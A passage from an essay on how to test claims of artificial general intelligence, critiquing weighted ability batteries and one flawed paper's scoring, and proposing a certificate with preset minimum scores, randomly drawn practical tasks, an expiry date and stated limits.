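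The illustration works against the argument. GPT-5's total rises from 57 to 64 under these weights because the subjects it was already good at count for more. The imaginary system with no memory storage rises from 90 to 93, although Reynolds thinks equal weights penalise this failure too little. The theory treats storage and retrieval as one broad ability, and splitting it left storage with half the weight. Changing the weights therefore cannot replace a minimum score for an indispensable ability. Even if that ability had a weight of 20 percent, a system without it could still score 80.

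Reynolds's second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that most testers examine a system only once. A model that scores 70 percent today might score 30 percent tomorrow on similar problems if its success depended on material still in the conversation. Reynolds proposes retesting after delays, without the earlier conversation, to measure whether the system has kept what testers taught it.

Another proposed measure correlates the ten scores before and after such a change to see whether the profile keeps its shape. It would show perfect stability even if every score fell by half, so testers also need to report the size of any drop.

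### Whether a human list suits machines

Cattell, Horn and Carroll found their broad abilities by studying how people differ. Factor studies of language models have not found the same structure, and Ilić and Gignac got impossible results when they tested the hierarchy they expected. Testers therefore cannot assume, as they could with a person, that a model which does well on one working-memory test will do well on another.

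Speed is a clear example of a human measure that fits machines poorly. A person's speed depends partly on the brain, but a company can make the same model faster by renting better chips. Burnell and colleagues therefore leave speed out of their ten faculties and recommend reporting it separately. They also point out that AI systems have some abilities people lack, such as perceiving the world by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

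It is harder to decide whether a memory test should allow outside aids. Many systems make up for weak memory by rereading earlier conversations or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they can hide the missing ability and break down over weeks of work. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use, and would give human participants the same tools. The choice should depend on what the test is meant to show. Allowing the aids suits an employer, who mostly cares whether the assistant knows on Friday what she told it on Monday, but a scientist who wants to know what the model itself has learned must test it without them.

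The list can still help in choosing which topics to test. An AI that is supposed to match an adult should be able to do what adults can do, and a century of research on people is a sensible guide to what that includes. But the theory does not justify adding up the ten scores and treating the sum as a measure of one attribute in a machine, which would need evidence of invariance between people and machines.

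*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that the human theory and language models are fundamentally incompatible. Reddy gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions on four of the broad abilities, then scored the answers both by exact match with the expected answer and by using a language model to judge whether they contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two scores correlated at only 0.175. On general knowledge, every model scored 100 percent on exact match, while the judge's scores ranged from 25 to 62 percent.

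These figures are better evidence of faulty scoring than of anything about the nature of machines. An answer that exactly matches the correct one should also satisfy the judge. Reddy explains the gap with the example of a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" when the key has only "Paris". That answer fails the exact match but satisfies the judge, which is the opposite of the pattern in the general-knowledge results. A software error that counted every answer as a match would explain those results more simply.

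The paper's IQ scores are no easier to trust. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets an IQ of 121 and Gemini 3 Pro gets 115, even though Flash did worse on all four abilities according to the judge, and by exact match did worse on three and tied on the fourth. A second way of calculating IQ gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 81. Reddy also says there are nine models but lists one of them twice.

Reddy's formal claims add little. Reddy states as a "theorem" that the general factor in language models depends on training data, design, prompts and the way models split up text, and shares nothing with human *g*, but offers no proof. Reddy also puts the odds of eight models all getting 50 questions right by chance at about 1 in 10¹²⁰, assuming that each model answers by tossing a coin. But it would be unsurprising if eight competent pupils all got full marks on 50 easy questions. Reddy's warning about format is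 fair, since exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong for being a full sentence.

### Exposure and prediction

A battery can suffer from training exposure as badly as a single test. Many of the human tests behind the AGI score are decades old and widely described in books and articles. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by specifying tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can write new questions or reword old ones. This makes memorised answers less useful, but two testers who write different questions may give the same model different scores. Keeping questions private prevents exposure only until testers put them to a model that runs on its maker's computers, where the maker could record them. Retiring each question after one use would be safer, and publishing it afterwards would let outsiders check its quality.

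Nobody has shown that the totals predict anything outside the battery. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how the faculties relate to practical work.

Fourati offers some outside support for the coherence measure. GPT-5 scores 24 percent on that measure, while its arithmetic mean is 58 percent. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the coherence score. GPT-4's coherence score of 7 percent is also close to its 6 percent on a hard reasoning test. But percentages on different tests are not in the same units, and scores on a harder set of puzzles would have been closer to the result of an even harsher formula. Two models are also too few to show a relation, because any two measures that both rise from GPT-4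 to GPT-5 will correlate perfectly.

The study of models at work, proposed earlier as a test of coursework marks, could also test these totals. The AGI score would have to predict the job ratings better than a plain average of ordinary benchmarks, which already did fairly well in Zhu's study.

### A certificate that someone could defend

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he held much the same view. As AGI Society noted, neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so nobody could check the claim. Aguilera Briones similarly points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much effort and help each side may use.

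A useful certificate would settle such things in advance. The invented example below is for a household and office robot.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system can learn and carry out ordinary household and clerical work about as well as a competent adult |
| System | One version of the model, with its robot body, controller, tools and saved notes |
| Ability tests | Four new tests, in different formats, for each of eight abilities |
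| Practical tasks | Ten tasks that independent testers draw by lot from a list of 200 after the makers freeze the software |
| Settings | 60 homes and 20 offices, drawn at random from volunteers in three regions |
| Minimum scores | One for each ability, set so that 90 percent of competent adults would pass them all |
| External criterion | Ratings from supervisors after a month of trial work |
| Attempts | One registered attempt, with every result published |
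| Expiry | Twelve months, or as soon as the makers change the system |
| Not tested | Driving, childcare, other languages, and projects longer than a month |

The entry for the system should name the harness (the software that connects a model to a test) as well as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's, which preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are genuine, but they belong to different systems. Issuers should also not combine the successes of several systems from one company. OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of Huang's remark, but a stronger internal model produced the proof, and GPT-6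 Astra only formalised and checked it.

The external criterion provides a check on both the battery and its minimums. If systems that passed the battery did no better in the month of trial work than systems that narrowly failed, the minimums would be in the wrong place or the battery would be measuring the wrong abilities. Issuers would need to collect ratings of trial work for many AI systems and could not use ratings from studies of people instead.

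An expiry date is sensible even though a frozen model doesn't lose skills, because its makers will probably update it and homes will fill up with appliances that are new to it. Negative verdicts go out of date faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. By September, the conclusion that AI could not do such puzzles was wrong.

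Issuers should put the limits in the main statement, since qualifications tend to disappear when people repeat a result, as the word "perhaps" did from MIRI's comment on the coffee test. The wording might be:

> This version reached the minimum on all eight abilities and completed nine of ten tasks in the homes and offices we sampled. We did not test driving, childcare, other languages or projects longer than a month, so we make no claim about them.

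### Places for the coffee and the course

The coffee test could be one of the practical tasks. A pass would be direct evidence that the system can make coffee in homes like those sampled, and some evidence that it can combine vision, planning and movement. Choosing tasks at random also repairs part of Hall's economic argument. If ten tasks are drawn from a list of 200, coffee has a 5 percent chance of being included, so a company would gain little by building a robot that can do nothing else. Teaching the robot to learn chores in general might be the cheaper way to pass. A certificate for office software should leave out the coffee test, because that certificate wouldn't cover kitchen work.

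A course belongs with the tests of learning and memory. The invented subject with a delayed retest, suggested earlier, would test the storage of new memories, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. A full degree would test far more, but a robot would have to remain the same version for three or four years to earn it, and the result would apply to a version its makers had long since replaced.
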